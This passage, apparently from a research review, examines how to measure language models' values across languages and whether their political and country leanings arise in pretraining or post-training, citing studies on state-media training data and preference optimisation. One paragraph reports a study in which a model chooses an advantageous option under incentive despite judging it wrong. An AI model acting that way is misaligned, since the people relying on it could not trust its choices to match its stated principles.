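The researcher therefore needs a group of respondents who differ on the construct, and it isn't obvious who they should be. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that some studies treat a model as one individual and others treat it as a population. They argue that researchers should justify this choice, because psychologists calibrate a questionnaire to a defined population.

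### Choosing a sample

Researchers could treat each model as one respondent. If a questionnaire passed an invariance test on a large and varied set of models, they could compare the models' average scores in Thai and English. They could also score other models of the same kind using the same loadings and intercepts.

Such a set is hard to assemble. A leaderboard on Hugging Face listed about 4,500 open models, but Sühr and colleagues note that many of them derive from very few pretrained ones. Suppose a sample has 100 models, 20 from each of five parents, and parentage accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in their scores. The average over the sample is then only as precise as an average over

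$$\frac{100}{1 + 19 \times 0.8} \approx 6$$

unrelated models, whereas researchers usually want a few hundred respondents for a multi-group factor analysis. A random sample of new derivatives would also consist mostly of Qwen models.

Even a large enough set of independent models may differ mainly in something other than the construct. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation in these scores. Models high on this component agreed more than others with items about feelings and inner life, and less with socially desirable items. The figure probably overstates the component's share of the variation in the raw answers, because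 each score keeps only the main pattern within its questionnaire. This interpretation of the component is also partial, since six properties of the items, as rated by people, explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences in how strongly items were tied to it.

A questionnaire meant to measure benevolence might instead measure how readily models describe themselves as having feelings. If its items had the same loadings and intercepts in English and Thai, it would still pass the invariance test, and researchers would mistake differences in self-description for differences in benevolence.

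Repeated draws from one model are much easier to collect. However, if researchers ask each question in a new conversation with a fixed prompt, the answers are statistically independent. The expected covariance between any two items is then zero, so there is no factor to find. If researchers ask the whole questionnaire in one conversation, the answers can correlate, but only because each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones.

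Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, using a single conversation for each run. They had to leave out 18 items because the answers never varied. The item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's answers to this item and 36 per cent in people's.

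If repeated draws from a model passed an invariance test between English and Thai, a researcher could conclude that the model's random variation follows the same pattern in both languages. This would not justify comparing the average answers, because variation around one position does not show how the answers would change if the position itself moved.

Researchers can create more variation by assigning the model a different persona in each conversation. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a multi-group factor analysis of simulated men and women. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 for the metric and 0.932 for the scalar. Under Chen's cut-off of a 0.01 drop in CFI, the simulated data support equal loadings but not equal intercepts. Sühr and colleagues report that personas did not make their personality questionnaire invariant between models and people.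 Simulated people may follow a construct too closely. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) describes a study of a social-emotional scale in which simulated answers to new items gave discrimination parameters, which correspond to loadings, far above those from human answers.

If persona responses passed an invariance test, researchers could compare the averages that a model attributes to imagined populations of English and Thai speakers. Those averages reflect the model's knowledge of these groups or its stereotypes about them. They are poor evidence of its value prior because every answer comes from an assigned role.

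Some developers of open models also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A model's leanings may change as it trains, so checkpoints could differ on the construct. If they passed the invariance test, researchers could compare how far training moved the model in each language. But each checkpoint closely resembles the one before it. If the answers to each item correlate at 0.95 from one checkpoint to the next, 100 checkpoints provide about as much information on the correlation between two items as five unrelated models would. Early checkpoints also process Thai poorly, so much of the variation would be in comprehension. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest using checkpoints for a different purpose, to find out where the shared component they report comes from.

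### The same model in two languages

A model can answer the English and Spanish versions of a questionnaire in separate conversations, with the same weights and no memory of the first. A bilingual person who has just completed one version will remember it while completing the other, so researchers usually give each person only one. With models, researchers can measure the gap between languages for every item and model without worrying that the two versions went to different kinds of respondents.

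Let $d_{jm}$ be the Spanish answer minus the English answer for item $j$ and model $m$. If the loadings are the same in both languages and noise is negligible,

$$d_{jm} = \delta_j + \lambda_j \Delta_m$$

where $\delta_j$ is the shift in the item's intercept and $\Delta_m$ is the change in the model's level on the construct. Using the same weights does not make $\Delta_m$ zero, because a model may really lean more towards tradition when it works in Spanish.

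Suppose five items about tradition all have a loading of 0.8. In Spanish, a model answers four of them 0.4 points higher and the fifth 1.0 points higher. Two explanations fit these answers perfectly. The model's level may have risen by 0.5, which would raise every answer by 0.4 points, with a poor translation adding another 0.6 points to the fifth. Or the level may be unchanged, and all five translations may make agreement easier.

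Testing more models only partly solves the problem. For any constant $c$, adding $c$ to every $\Delta_m$ and subtracting $\lambda_j c$ from every $\delta_j$ leaves all the predicted gaps unchanged. A researcher can tell from the data that the fifth item is inconsistent with the other four, or that one model shifts more than another, but not how far the models shift on average. That would require knowing from another source that at least one item is sound.

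An item that is out of line with the others may still be sound. For example, a model may view obedience to parents differently in Spanish while its other views stay the same. A differential item functioning (DIF) test would flag the obedience item whether the item was faulty or the model's view differed between languages.

Researchers can at least compare how much a model's answer to an item changes between languages with how much it changes when the item is reworded in one language. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the 62 statements of the Political Compass, the average answers to each statement correlated with those for the original wording at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. So some change in the answers to individual items is normal even when the language stays the same.

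### Value questions in English and Chinese

We have found no machine-learning preprint that runs multi-group factor analysis or a formal DIF test across languages on the answers models give as themselves to questions about values, although psychology journals may contain such a study. Libovický examined the correlations between such answers, which is related to configural invariance. Two other studies compare languages more directly.

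Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft, put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3. They used the survey's own wording in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each question 300 times per model and language. They then estimated ideology with an item-response model, a relative of the factor model for answers in ordered categories:

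$$P(y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ideology of respondent $i$, with higher values more conservative, $a_j$ is how sharply item $j$ separates liberal from conservative respondents, and $b_{jk}$ is the ideology at which a respondent has a 50% chance of giving answer $k$ or a higher one.

Ideology varied more between languages than between models. Han and Liu also had the models read a short political text before answering. Conservative texts had their largest effect in English, and liberal texts had theirs in simplified Chinese.

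The item parameters $a_j$ and $b_{jk}$ have no index for language, so the analysis seems to assume invariance instead of testing it. If the Chinese version of a question makes a conservative answer easier to give, the difference will shift the estimate of $\theta$, and every model will look more conservative in Chinese. A translation effect common to all four models would produce the main finding even if no model's ideology changed. The estimated effects of the texts are less exposed to this problem, because Han and Liu compare answers with and without a text in the same language, so a constant shift in an item cancels out. But they also had to translate the texts, which may be more persuasive in one language than in another.

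When Han and Liu added about 6,800 human respondents to the analysis, they included a second dimension to account for systematic differences between people and models, but they describe no similar adjustment for language. The simplified Chinese data also lack some sensitive questions that the survey did not ask in mainland China, and contain about a seventh fewer answers. An item-response model can compensate for missing questions only if the remaining ones work the same way in every language.

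Letting $a_j$ and $b_{jk}$ differ by language would turn this into an invariance test, but four models are too few for one. The 300 repetitions show how much each model's answers vary, but still leave only four models for estimating each item's parameters in a language.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing individual items. They gave nine models 157 items from seven questionnaires, including the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, five times each in Chinese and English. For each item, they estimated the effects of the model, the language and the combination of the two. On average, the models scored higher in Chinese on purity, loyalty and authority, and lower on fairness.

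Sha and colleagues decline to call the item differences conventional differential item functioning (DIF), because they did not adjust for the underlying trait. They are right to be cautious, because they compare each model with itself whether or not its level on that trait has changed.

Missing answers make the item comparisons harder to interpret. The models gave no usable answer to 17.2 per cent of items in English and 9.5 per cent in Chinese. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 44.9 and 30.7 per cent. The team could compute a language gap only for items that a model answered in both languages. Loyalty and purity, two of the foundations with higher scores in Chinese, were among the dimensions with the most missing answers, at 26.7 and 21.7 per cent.

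The team also asked a question up to five times if the model declined or gave an invalid reply, and kept the first valid answer. A model that declines 80 per cent of the time would still give an answer in $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 per cent, of cases. Many recorded scores may therefore come from replies that are atypical of the model.

The models remained recognisable across languages. A classifier trained on their English responses identified the right model in up to 78 per cent of the Chinese runs, and one trained on Chinese reached 73 per cent in English, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Some differences between the models therefore seem to persist in both languages, although they could be differences in answering habits rather than values.

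*Rating the Raters* (2026) is mathematically closer to a DIF test. It tests whether each of nine models is unusually severe on each of ten hate speech rating items, given the model's general severity. Thirty of the 90 model-item combinations were significant. But the models were judging other people's comments, so the result is about how they apply rating criteria, not what they value.

### Simulated employees in Lithuania

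The most thorough test of factor structure uses personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, started from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about their work. They gave 37 models profiles of 100 of these people, including age, education and role, and had the models answer as each person. They then compared the factor loadings in the simulated and real answers using Tucker's coefficient of congruence. For loadings $u_j$ and $v_j$ on the same factor, this is

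$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2 \sum_j v_j^2}}$$

A congruence coefficient of 1 means that the two sets of loadings are proportional. The coefficient can be high by chance when all the loadings are positive and of similar size. For example, loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a congruence of 0.97 with the same numbers in reverse order. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times to find out how high the coefficient would be by chance.

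| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average by chance | Models significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 35 |

The last column leaves out models for which the factor analysis gave no valid solution. Work engagement has the highest raw congruence coefficient, but the evidence is much stronger for work performance, because chance alone would produce a far lower coefficient there.

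Scales for different constructs were also harder to distinguish in the simulated employees' answers than in the real employees' answers. Researchers often test whether scales are distinguishable, which is called discriminant validity, with the ratio of correlations between items on different scales to correlations between items on the same scale. If the ratio exceeds 0.85, the two scales may be measuring the same thing. On average, 67 per cent of the pairs of scales exceeded this limit in the models' answers, compared with 33 per cent in the employees' own. The models seem to turn each profile into a generally good or bad employee and answer accordingly. If a model's answers also failed to distinguish tradition from security, two of Schwartz's values, comparing each value separately would mean little.

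Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried to test for measurement invariance, but dropped the test because the confirmatory factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales. Such models would probably converge even less reliably on the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which has only two portraits for most values.

They also gave models the questionnaire in Lithuanian and English with the same 30 profiles. Item averages differed by 0.26 points between languages, about five times the 0.05-point difference between repeated runs in one language. Each profile should keep the intended respondent the same in both languages, so this gap is hard to attribute to a change in the model's own values. It could come from the translation, from differences in how the model uses the answer scale, or from the model portraying the same employee differently in each language.

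### Why matching fails even on ability tests

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used a much larger sample of models in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 open models 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a general knowledge test in seven. Both tests measure ability, so every question has a correct answer. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination separately in each language. Difficulty roughly corresponds to an intercept in the factor model, and discrimination to a loading.

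On the mathematics test, item difficulty correlated at about 0.5 between pairs of languages, but item discrimination correlated at only about 0.1. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves within one language, the discrimination estimates from the halves correlated at 0.61, so estimation error does not explain the low correlation between languages. An item that separates good models from bad ones in English may therefore do so poorly in Thai, which amounts to a failure of metric invariance. There is no obvious reason to expect value questions to be more stable across languages than mathematics questions, though they might be.

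A DIF test matches respondents on ability, but Dhar and colleagues explain that this matching is ill-defined when the same models form both groups. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of problems correctly in English and 40 per cent in Swahili. Matching the model with itself would treat its ability as equal in both languages, so nearly every Swahili item would look faulty. Matching on total score would instead pair this model's Swahili answers with a much weaker model's English answers.

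The researchers used anchor items to get around this. They assumed that the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages worked equally well in all of them, and used those items to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested the other items and found significant differential item functioning (DIF) in 48.3 per cent on the mathematics test and 31.8 per cent on the knowledge test. Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge test, at 69 per cent. These percentages may be too high if many of the models share parents, because the significance tests treat the models as independent.

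The anchors come from the same data as the items they help to test, so if every Swahili item shifted in the same way, the analysis would attribute the shift to lower ability. This matters little to someone looking for unusually bad items, but a researcher comparing values most needs to explain such a shift.

The design would still be worth repeating with value questions, since it could identify items that function differently in one language. It would also take little computing time. Dhar and colleagues collected all their answers in about 280 hours on one graphics processor.

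### Anchoring vignettes for models

Anchoring vignettes might allow researchers to put answers from different languages on a common scale without relying on the questionnaire's own items. A model would rate itself and several invented people on the same scale in each language. Suppose it rates its own support for tradition as 3 in English and 4 in Spanish. If it rates two invented people 2 and 4 in English but 3 and 5 in Spanish, its own rating falls between theirs in both languages, and the one-point rise probably comes from how it uses the scale. If it rates them 2 and 4 in both languages, its own rating rises to equal that of the more traditional person, which suggests a real change.

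Researchers do not seem to have applied invariance tests to language models, but two studies use related designs. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), models assessed political figures in several languages. On average, the assessments were most positive in Arabic and Chinese and least positive in Russian. The researchers did not assume that scores were comparable across languages, so they disregarded these differences in the average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports ratings of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Any effect a language has on the answer scale applies to all four countries when they are rated in that language, so the researchers could separate it from the effect of using a different language for each country.

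Vignettes work only if respondents rate themselves the way they rate others, and models may not. When Plisiecki and colleagues told models to answer as a typical human, their answers to many items differed less from model to model. A score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the shared component. A reluctance to claim human experiences would lower a model's self-ratings but not its ratings of invented people, so vignettes could not correct for it. Questions about public issues may be less affected than questions about feelings. In the data of Sha and colleagues, models left 27.4 per cent of emotional stability items unanswered, compared with less than 3.4 per cent of social dominance items.

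The invented people must also seem equally traditional in both languages. A model may treat a woman who worships every week as living in England when the vignette is in English, and in Egypt when it is in Arabic. Each vignette should therefore name the same country in every translation. Several teams should translate the vignettes independently, and bilingual raters should check that the translations convey the same level of the value.

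A trial would need more than two vignettes per value. With $k$ vignettes, a self-rating can take $2k + 1$ positions, so two vignettes allow only five positions and seven allow 15. The model should rate each person, and itself, in separate conversations and with the scale in both directions. Researchers should drop any vignettes that a model ranks in a different order in the two languages. Even then, the method would correct only for a general difference in scale use, not for a single mistranslated question.

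The trial could also include errors of known size, which would be much harder to arrange with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can intervene directly on a model and check whether its scores change as the theory predicts. In one condition, researchers could instruct the model to hold more traditional views only when it answers in Spanish. In another, they could leave the instructions unchanged and make the Spanish answer labels milder. If the vignettes work, the corrected score should rise in the first condition and stay the same in the second.

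## Whether the values come from pretraining or later training

A chat model's leaning could come from the text its developers chose for pretraining or from the replies they favoured in post-training. Researchers can test this by giving the same questions to the chat model and the base model behind it. If the base model already leans, the leaning came from pretraining. But a base model has only learned to continue text, so researchers first need a way to get answers from it.

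### Questioning a model that was never trained to answer

The usual method is to write the question as an unfinished document that stops just before the answer, then read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses this format to compare versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, and shows the options in eight orders. It treats the base model's result as a description only, because the same format gives inaccurate results for chat models, which are designed for user messages enclosed in special markers.

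The researcher should then check how much total probability the model assigns to the letters A and B. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, call this total compliance. It was at least 0.99 for six of the seven base models they studied, but only 0.0004 for the base version of Mistral 7B, so any preference that model shows between A and B reflects only a tiny share of its probability.

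Chat models can fail the same check for trivial reasons. The chat version of GLM 4 starts every reply with a line break, so the letters had almost no probability until Bladon and Bent supplied the line break. Yi 1.5's chat version often opens with a bracket. It looked more favourable to China than its base model before they corrected for this, and less favourable afterwards.

A model's high compliance doesn't show that its answers depend on the question. For example, a model that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each in every scenario has perfect compliance and a perfectly neutral score.

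Another approach is to let the model write freely and classify the stance of the text. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) add "Response:" after each question when they test a base model, collect five replies, and have GPT-4o estimate how likely each one is to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. This avoids answer letters, but a base model's reply may go off topic, leaving no stance to classify.

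In an early study, *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave the eleven political tests mentioned earlier to chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the chat models scored left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre. However, 42 per cent of the base models' replies were unusable. In a sample of their replies, the automatic classifier matched Rozado's own reading only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for chat models. The base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers, which land near the centre of these tests, and Rozado called the result inconclusive.

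A neutral score can therefore mean that the model has no leaning, that its leanings on different questions cancel out, or that the test failed. To rule out failure, researchers could include questions in the same format that have an obvious answer, such as a scenario in which one country bombs a hospital and the other treats the wounded. If a base model shows no preference even on these, its neutral scores on harder questions are weak evidence that it has no leaning.

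Researchers can also try a test that suits base models better. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by the probability a model gave them. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the base version of Gemma 2 2B did, while Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so the difference can't simply be that some words are more common in one model's training text. This result covers only two small models, but it shows that a base model can have a measurable leaning.

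### Seven base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent argue that models acquire their preferences between countries in post-training. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries and filled in the names from a list of eight, which gives 28 pairs. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and the other shoots it down. Bladon and Bent tested seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, each in a base and a chat version, in English, French and Chinese.

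Each pair of countries appears in both orders, and averaging the two results cancels any preference for the letter A or B. The scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in China's favour, so a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted *less* justifiably, so a model that really favours one country should switch its answer. They kept the 31 scenarios in which the two questions gave opposite answers in at least 70 per cent of the 42 combinations of model and language. This filter may exaggerate the effects, because they selected scenarios using the same answers they then analysed. It does not seem to create the effects, since their directions stayed the same under a looser filter that kept 75 scenarios.

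In English, the four Chinese models scored as follows, with positive numbers favouring China:

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The chat versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 were all less favourable to China than their base versions, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven shifts thus followed the developer's region, with Yi as the exception. Qwen's chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and no other chat version clearly favoured China.

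Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral, with scores between −0.73 and −0.15. They treat GLM separately because its base version behaves unlike the others, and they suspect its developer had already trained it on instruction-style data.

Seven models are a small sample. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would go the same way 12.5 per cent of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it includes GLM and Mistral, whose base version hardly ever answers. Without those two, four of five shifts go the expected way and the average shift is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.17).

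All seven base models, though "near neutral", scored below zero. By the same coin-tossing argument, that would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time, but the models all answered the same scenarios, which could have tilted them in the same direction. If the base models do lean slightly against China, post-training may only have made them more decisive. Multiplying a base score of −0.25 by four gives −1.0, about what the chat versions of Llama and Gemma scored. Greater decisiveness could explain the results for all three Western models and Yi without post-training adding any new preference.

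It cannot explain Qwen's score, which changed sign and became large. The preference also appeared with invented countries. Of these, Qwen's chat version rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. The preference shrank by only about half when the researchers instructed the model to be neutral.

Yet when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, it almost always chose option B, whichever country that was. Its written verdicts therefore favoured China no more often than the other country. The probabilities still leaned towards China when it chose, but only by 0.84. So the strongest case in the study is a clear change in probabilities that a user might rarely see in Qwen's final answers.

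Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or lets the test detect an existing one. Their Chinese-language results give some reason to suspect that preferences exist before post-training. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, by 0.32 on average. The chat models shifted more, by 0.52 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). The researchers used another language model to translate the scenarios, so the translations could be responsible for the shift. If they are not, the base models seem to have learned different associations from Chinese and English text.

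The French results are harder to interpret. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). But the letters received only 9 per cent of the model's probability in English and 60 per cent in French, so the two scores cover very different shares of its possible replies.

### Political text in the training data

The case that the values come from pretraining starts with the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training data is published and does not overlap. They drew random samples of English documents, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

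Another model then recorded whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the data is $(S - O)/(S + O)$. Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting advice applications. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, paired each version with twelve different instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

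| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Instruction data | Instruction tuning OLMo 3 | 6.28 | 0.96 |
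| Preference data | Preference optimisation of OLMo 3 | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage. The measured ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be too low, because on news articles the classifier found 59 per cent of the left-leaning texts and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. About 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with 2.5 per cent of the post-training documents, but the ratio of left to right was higher in post-training.

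The OLMo 3 base model took the same side on the policies as its later versions, but less strongly. Its stances were statistically significant on six of the eight policies, as were Falcon's, while Pythia's were significant on four. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model is largely in place by the end of pretraining.

The correlations alone cannot establish that conclusion. Each is based on eight policies, so even the 0.92 for Dolma has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.99. A correlation also does not measure how strong the model's stances are, and would be the same if they were all half as strong.

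The pretraining datasets also resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. If a dataset's stances correlate at 0.96 with Dolma's, they must correlate at 0.77 or more with the OLMo base model's, even if OLMo never trained on that dataset. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a model got its stances from its own data. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associative and do not show that changing the data would change the model.

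Still, this is better evidence about base models than a score near the centre, because a test that did not work would not normally reproduce a pattern across eight policies. The OLMo base model probably has weak policy stances.

### Changing one stage and keeping the rest

Researchers can change one stage of training, keep the others the same, and question the finished chat models instead of the base models.

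Bhatia and colleagues tracked how models' values changed during post-training. They fine-tuned copies of each of several base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two public sets of requests and replies, and asked 550 questions on eleven topics at intervals during training. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72 per cent of its relevant replies are neutral. The other, Alpaca, contains text generated by a language model, and 67 per cent of its relevant replies are supportive.

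The models came to answer like their training data, often early in training. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral reply by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 15 points. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. The WildChat result also gives some support to Rozado's 2024 suggestion that chat models have similar political leanings partly because developers train them on text from ChatGPT.

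Preference optimisation, the next stage, usually changed much less. On abortion, three common algorithms moved the probability of any stance by at most 13 points. On climate change, two of the algorithms raised support by 20 and 27 points, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the changes as minimal is too strong there.

The small changes seem to result partly from the data. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected replies mostly take the same position and differ in style. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with the DPO algorithm changed the models' stances substantially. DPO worked best when the preferred replies agreed with what the model had learned in fine-tuning. The PPO algorithm still barely changed the models' stances on immigration, because it penalises a model for moving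 away from its starting point. A developer could therefore change a model's politics through preference optimisation, but would need pairs whose replies take opposing political positions.

Bhatia and colleagues show that fine-tuning can set a model's stance on a topic. They deliberately did not measure what pretraining contributes, leaving that to others.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the best experiment on pretraining. The team started with the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same instruction tuning in English and asked it 144 questions about China's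 leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time when questioned in Chinese; 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two sets raised the figure by less, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general and part from state scripting. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

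Since the post-training was identical, it cannot have caused the differences between the three versions. The leaning came from the added text and remained after the English instruction tuning. However, the effect may not be the same size in commercial models. The scripted articles were among the last texts the model was trained on before instruction tuning, and models tend to retain late material better. A model with more Chinese in its original training data would probably also shift less.

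Waight and colleagues show that state-coordinated text is common in real training data. They found that 1.64 per cent of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set, overlapped substantially with known state-coordinated articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in place. The share can be higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

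Commercial models behave as this account predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for questions about other subjects. Models also praised the government more in the local language than in English where the press was less free. This comparison covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the pattern also holds for GPT-5.5. These comparisons are correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ in other ways, and their citizens may write more favourably about the government for reasons other than state scripting.

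Pretraining can also affect a model's values through post-training. In preference optimisation, developers often use a reward model, usually built from an existing language model, to score replies by how much people are expected to like them. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models and found the same difference as in the base models. Those built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The difference remained when one developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, and it persisted in new reward models that the researchers trained themselves.

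In the standard theory of this method, if the base model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ and the reward is $r(x,y)$, the trained model's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. For two replies $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} + \beta\,[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]$$

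The first term on the right is the base model's preference, which post-training adds to but does not erase. The second comes from the reward, which can reflect the leaning of the base model that the reward model was built from. Post-training can therefore introduce a value that originated in another model's pretraining.

### Countries, policies and moral judgements

Much of Bladon and Bent's disagreement with Ceron and colleagues comes from measuring different things. A model's opinion on free childcare is little help in predicting whether it would side with China or Canada over an airspace violation, so both findings could be true of the same model.

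Differences in training data could also plausibly explain why preferences between countries would appear later in training than stances on policy. On most of the eight policies, the pretraining and post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined lean the same way, so post-training strengthens stances the base model already has. For countries, developers in different regions may have post-training data that lean in opposite directions, so their chat models can diverge even if their base models are alike. This explanation is untested, because neither team gave its questions to the other's models. Bladon and Bent suggest using OLMo's published training stages next, which would show whether preferences between countries do appear later.

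The results of Bladon and Bent and those of Waight and colleagues come closer to a real conflict, since both studies examined attitudes to China. But Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, mostly in Chinese, while Bladon and Bent's main results concern disputes with other countries, in English. A model could describe the Communist Party in official language and still blame China for shooting down an aircraft. The results conflict only if the claim that bias "originates in post-training rather than in pretraining" covers every kind of attitude to a country, and the experiment with scripted news rules out that broad reading.

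*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions for patterns of internal activity corresponding to the five moral foundations. The base models already had separable patterns for all five. Post-training strengthened the patterns in some model families and weakened them in others. However, a model can distinguish an appeal to loyalty from an appeal to care without giving priority to either. The study is therefore good evidence that models learn moral concepts in pretraining, but much weaker evidence about where their moral priorities come from.

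*Principled Under Pressure* finds that OLMo 3 has a gap between what it judges to be right and what it chooses under an incentive, both before and after post-training. In the base model, the incentive adds 0.017 to the gap. Preference optimisation then makes the model more likely, by 0.011, to choose the advantageous option even when nothing is at stake. Both effects are very small, but they suggest that parts of a single moral tendency can arise at different stages of training.

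Comparing models from different developers cannot separate the effects of pretraining and later training. As *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* points out, a developer's region affects the training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules all at once. A better experiment would pretrain two base models on different text, give each of them two kinds of post-training, and question the four resulting chat models. Suppose the two models score 1.0 and 1.5 in favour of China after the first kind of post-training, and 3.0 and 3.5 after the second. Pretraining then accounts for a difference of 0.5 and post-training for 2.0. If the scores after the second kind were instead 3.0 and 5.0, the gap due to pretraining would have grown from 0.5 to 2.0, which would mean that the second kind of post-training brings out a leaning that pretraining had left mostly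 hidden.

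## Whether the values survive local fine-tuning

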